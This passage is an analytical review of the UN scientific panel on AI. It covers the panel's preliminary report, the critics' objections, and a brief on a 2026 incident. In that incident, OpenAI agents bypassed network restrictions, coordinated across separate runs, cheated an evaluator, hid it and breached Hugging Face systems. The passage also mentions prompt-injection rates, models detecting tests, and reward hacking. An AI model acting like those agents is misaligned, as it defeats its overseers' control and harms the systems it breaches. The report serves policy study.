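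Conflicts can also arise from the evidence the Panel uses. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel warns about AI companies testing their own systems, yet relies heavily on figures from those companies or organisations close to them. This is partly unavoidable because the Panel cannot run its own tests, but it could label such figures and explain how it allowed for their origin.

Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had also relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired. This makes the two reports less independent of each other than they may look, so governments should not treat their agreement as two separate confirmations. The Safety Report was still a natural source for a panel with three months to write, and many other experts worked on it.

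Tucker and colleagues suspect a related effect in the choice of subjects. They argue that the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they don't doubt those members' integrity. In October, three of the five published *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), which questions why the Panel chose the OpenAI case for its first brief and again criticises the Panel's "structural opacity". The case was not among the possible subjects Ressa listed for the Assembly in June, which included the environment, child safety and financial markets. A panel that is free to respond to events will sometimes depart from its plans, and the Panel could answer much of this criticism by publishing a short explanation of each choice.

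### Requests for recommendations

Many governments want advice from the Panel as well as evidence. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", particularly for developing countries. China also hoped for practical recommendations, and the Philippines asked for some specific to developing countries. Algeria asked where countries with limited resources should focus their efforts.

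Bengio said that the Panel makes no recommendations, and that if it did, it would be "very quickly politicized" and would struggle to stick to the evidence. He said governments should bring their own values and preferences to the Global Dialogue and decide there. Ressa told delegates that recommending policies was "your job".

Developing countries were not united on this. India endorsed the G77 statement but, speaking for itself, urged the Panel to avoid "policy prescription" and keep strictly to its mandate. India also wanted AI's benefits for development to get as much attention as its risks.

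The restriction means the Panel doesn't have to choose between governments' priorities, but it is harder on countries with few AI experts. Rich governments can hire specialists to turn a scientific assessment into policy, while these countries may be left with a list of problems, which is why the G77 asked for more.

In practice, the Preliminary Report comes close to giving policy advice, although it names no particular law or country. It states that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding laws with voluntary measures such as codes of ethics and technical standards. It also calls for more sustained talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. In the report, the Panel also offers to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". Such tasks could help the Panel answer questions that matter to poorer countries, but governments could also use them to steer its agenda.

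The Panel could be more useful if it compared what different policies cost, where governments have tried them and what happened, while leaving the choice to each country. One of its planned briefs, on how well existing governance instruments work, could provide some of this, but the Panel says evidence of their real-world effectiveness "remains thin".

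## What the Panel has published so far

By the end of September 2026, the Panel's website listed two publications. The Preliminary Report of 1 July covers AI as a whole. The thematic brief of 21 September is about a single security breach by AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision.

### The Preliminary Report

The members called their first report preliminary because they expect to keep revising it. They promised updates during the year and said they had covered only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. The report still appears to count as the first annual summary report, because the Panel calls the one due in 2027 the "next annual report" on its web page.

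The Preliminary Report has four parts. In the first, the Panel defines AI and explains why governments need an independent assessment of it now. The second presents eight findings that apply across subjects. The third has seven chapters, one on each working group's domain, which the table summarises. The fourth lists next steps and gaps in the evidence.

| Domain | Main finding | Example of the evidence |
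|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | AI is moving from answering questions to acting, and methods for testing it are falling behind | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard 2,500-question test, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring real gains where staff and infrastructure are ready | An assistant in one country's national health app was 93% accurate in first-line triage, against 85% for a comparable foreign tool |
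| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills and reorganised work, and nobody knows who will capture them | Forecasts range from under 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation |
| Security, systems and environment | Agents create new ways to attack critical infrastructure | Hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
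| Human rights, information and democracy | Governments should look at how systems are designed, not only at what they produce | Further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves most languages badly, and people use chatbots for mental health well ahead of the safety evidence | At least 24% of US adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship |
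| Management, governance and reliability | Governance tools are fragmented | More than 40 types exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

Many of the report's figures show how few countries and companies build AI. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and all other countries combined had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. The Panel concludes that most governments depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, even where their citizens can use them.

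The Panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI each week. A footnote elsewhere in its report suggests that such totals depend on what companies publish about their own products. OpenAI reported nearly a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and no company publishes a comparable total across services. The Panel's estimate is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can say how many people are counted twice.

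The Panel argues that people with access to AI do not necessarily benefit from it, and an experiment in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary school students illustrates why. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints and step-by-step guidance, and did 127% better. But when the researchers later tested what the students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

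The Panel draws a stronger conclusion about jobs than its evidence supports. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats this contrast as evidence that institutions shape how AI affects work. That may be true, but the US figure covers only one age group in selected occupations, so some of the difference could come from studying different groups of workers.

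### The evidence dilemma and the gaps

The report's unifying idea is the "evidence dilemma", for which the Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but by the time good evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it.

The Panel gives several reasons why evidence arrives late. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems and choose much of what government experts see. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, which inflates its score. Many older tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

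As partial remedies, researchers can build tests in which models carry out realistic tasks, examine what happens inside a model, and track how it behaves after release. But realistic tests cost much more than a quiz, and few organisations have paid for them. Only a closed model's developer can grant the access needed to examine its internal workings.

The fourth part of the report names seven areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

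- whether gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy
- what AI will do to jobs
- how far AI helps non-state groups misuse chemistry and biology
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals
- the full impact of its supply chain
- whether governance tools work
- how AI's effects on individuals add up to effects on a society

The Panel also uses this part to interpret its mandate's restriction to non-military AI. It excludes military AI and lethal autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. Misuse by non-state groups stays within its scope. This leaves open how the Panel would treat a civilian system that an army adopts.

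### How quickly the figures date

In the executive summary, the Panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The measurements come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A chart in the report shows this length doubling every 6.6 months up to October 2024 and every 4.6 months since.

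If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every 6.6 months, it grows to about 3.5 times its starting level in a year, compared with about 6 times if it doubles every 4.6 months. A government that planned with the older rate would therefore expect agents to handle tasks a little over half as long as the newer rate implies after a year. If improvement continues at this pace, the Panel expects agents to soon complete work that takes programmers days or weeks.

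Test scores become outdated just as quickly, so a yearly report cannot keep them current. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the top score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The Panel's broader conclusion, that capabilities are improving faster than anyone can measure or govern them, is likely to remain accurate for longer than the figures supporting it.

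### From the launch to Geneva

Guterres presented the report to reporters on 1 July, with Bengio and Ressa joining remotely, according to the United Nations transcript. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said (UN News, 2026). Unlike the Panel, Guterres is free to urge governments to act. The evidence dilemma only partly supports his advice, because governments that act early may choose the wrong rules.

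The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later, on 6 July. The report was meant to provide "a common scientific starting point" for the discussion, but delegations had little time to check its hundreds of references. The Panel's web page had the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

The summary is less exact than the full text in at least one place. It states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The full text gives a figure of roughly 60%, starts from 1940 and limits the finding to the United States. A delegate reading in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish would have seen only the summary's version.

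The Dialogue gave governments a chance to influence what the Panel studies next, since the Panel promised to take the outcomes into account. The European Union defended the Panel's independence in its statement there.

Some people described the report's findings less cautiously than the report did. In a news story on the launch, Le Poidevin wrote that the complexity of AI's tasks was doubling every four to seven months, but the report limited this claim to certain software tasks. In a United Nations press release, Gill called the report's findings "independently verified", although the Panel had only reviewed existing research and its report apparently had no formal outside review.

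Ressa also went further than the report when she spoke to UN News of an "information Armageddon". The report describes the path from individual conversations with AI to effects on society as "poorly understood", though Ressa has studied online disinformation for years and may be right.

### The dispute over the definition of AI

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has made the most detailed criticism of the report's content. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

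The Panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither design nor objectives. In 2019, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also omits "human-defined" but still describes AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy.

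Salvaggio worries that countries without their own AI researchers will adopt this picture of AI, which he calls "the system from nowhere". Their officials might then ask what AI does without asking who set its goals, supplied its data or decided to release it. He blames the definition partly on Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks helps the industry by making its products look powerful. But he gives no evidence of how the Panel drafted the definition, and all 40 members had a say in the text.

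Salvaggio is right about the definition. He also rightly objects to the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" (a habit of flattering users), because companies trained the models in ways that encouraged this and then released them. But his claim that the people responsible for such harms are "effectively absent" from the report is too strong. On the same page, the Panel calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and traces it to choices in development and deployment. It also points out that private firms make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

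Salvaggio wrongly accuses the Panel of relying on benchmarks without acknowledging their limits. The same part of the report covers memorised answers, tests that have become too easy and models that recognise when they are being tested. His complaint about labour is stronger. The Panel calls human-labelled data a bottleneck and lists annotation as a part of the supply chain that needs more study, but it does not discuss annotators' pay or conditions.

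A definition also does not determine who is legally responsible. The AI Act's definition does not include the phrase "human-defined objectives", yet the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Panel could address much of Salvaggio's objection by adding a clause about the people and companies that design, train and deploy AI.

In July, Tucker and colleagues argued that the Panel covered the harms of existing AI in much less depth than catastrophic risk. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with the chapters on human rights and child safety, which deal largely with present harms such as sexual deepfakes, suicides linked to chatbots and dangerous medical mistranslations.

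They are more persuasive in arguing that the Panel should have built on instruments already in force, including the AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms, rather than dwelling on the weakness of untested ones. The Panel says that most of the necessary instruments already exist, but it says little about how particular laws have worked.

A critic in Tech Policy Press saw a contradiction between the Panel's warnings about concentration and its support for private investment in local data centres. A country's own companies could build these centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, US cloud services and OpenAI's models. The Panel itself warns that countries may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it, but it does not explain how private investment would avoid that outcome.

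The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, dismissed the whole report as a "citation collage" that lacked conviction, and blamed the Panel's non-prescriptive mandate. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this restraint as deliberate, since the report's purpose is to give policy discussions a common basis. The Panel cannot satisfy critics who want it to take sides unless governments change its mandate.

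### The Hugging Face brief

The Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers events between May and July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the brief.

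The Panel did not conduct its own investigation of the breach. It used disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

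The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people have no dependable way to steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel's press release for the brief, Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it. The system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended; it is capable of pursuing that goal; and its environment allows it to do so. He says all three came together this summer "in a real system, not a laboratory", and that people have also observed misaligned goals on other occasions.

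The three conditions are useful because each suggests a place to intervene: how companies train agents, which capabilities they let agents develop, and how well they secure the systems around them. But the conditions do not distinguish a minor incident from a disaster. An agent that breaks one rule in a badly secured test could meet all three, and people did eventually stop the activity at OpenAI.

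The Panel concludes that stopping it does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents. Greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it does. Training can produce such behaviour through reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, or reward tampering, where it interferes with the scoring itself. The Panel also notes that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

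The Panel declines to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but makes no recommendations.

In their October article, Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel mistook a corporate failure for a technical one. In their view, the agents had a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so they did what OpenAI had built them to do. They want more attention to the company's legal liability, which would justify action without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

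The two explanations are compatible. Many researchers call an agent misaligned if it pursues a badly specified goal by harmful means, and the company that trained it can still be responsible. The immediate lesson in the press release is about overlooked cybersecurity practices. The brief also discusses civil liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Technical evidence about what went wrong would help a court with both.

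The critics have a stronger case about language. The Panel includes a note explaining that words such as "seek" and "cheat" do not imply a humanlike mind, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". This also partly answers Salvaggio's earlier complaint. Yet Tucker and colleagues quote a passage in which agents "willingly" risked their reward for the group. The agents' actions can be observed, but attributing this motive to them assumes that their written messages are sincere accounts of why they acted.

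*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published a week before the brief, sought a middle ground between cybersecurity and AI safety researchers. It noted that many safety researchers saw such incidents mainly as a crisis of alignment. The Panel's account is closer to those researchers' view, although it also covers the security failures.

### Speed against review

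The Panel released the brief less than a month after METR's investigation, as an "advance unedited version", so that world leaders would have it for the General Assembly's High-level Week. A full review might have delayed it until after they had left. Two days after the release, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

In UN practice, "unedited" usually means that the language and format still need checking, not that the science is unfinished. Even so, there are signs of haste, such as a quotation from Qinghua Lu in the press release that contains almost the same sentence twice. More importantly, reports of other incidents involving OpenAI's agents were still emerging in the weeks before publication, so the Panel was interpreting a case whose full extent was not yet clear.

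The press release contains a much stronger claim than the Panel's web summary, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Xinhua put that claim in its headline, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). A later revision of the brief is unlikely to reach everyone who read the first news stories.

The Panel has promised to post updated versions at the same address and keep earlier ones available, so readers can see what changed. It could reduce the risk further by asking a few outside experts to check each brief over several days and publishing the established facts before its interpretation of them.

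### What is due next

The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That gives the Panel about ten months from the first report, roughly three times as long as it had for that one. The Panel also plans thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and possibly on AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The Preliminary Report gives no dates for the briefs.
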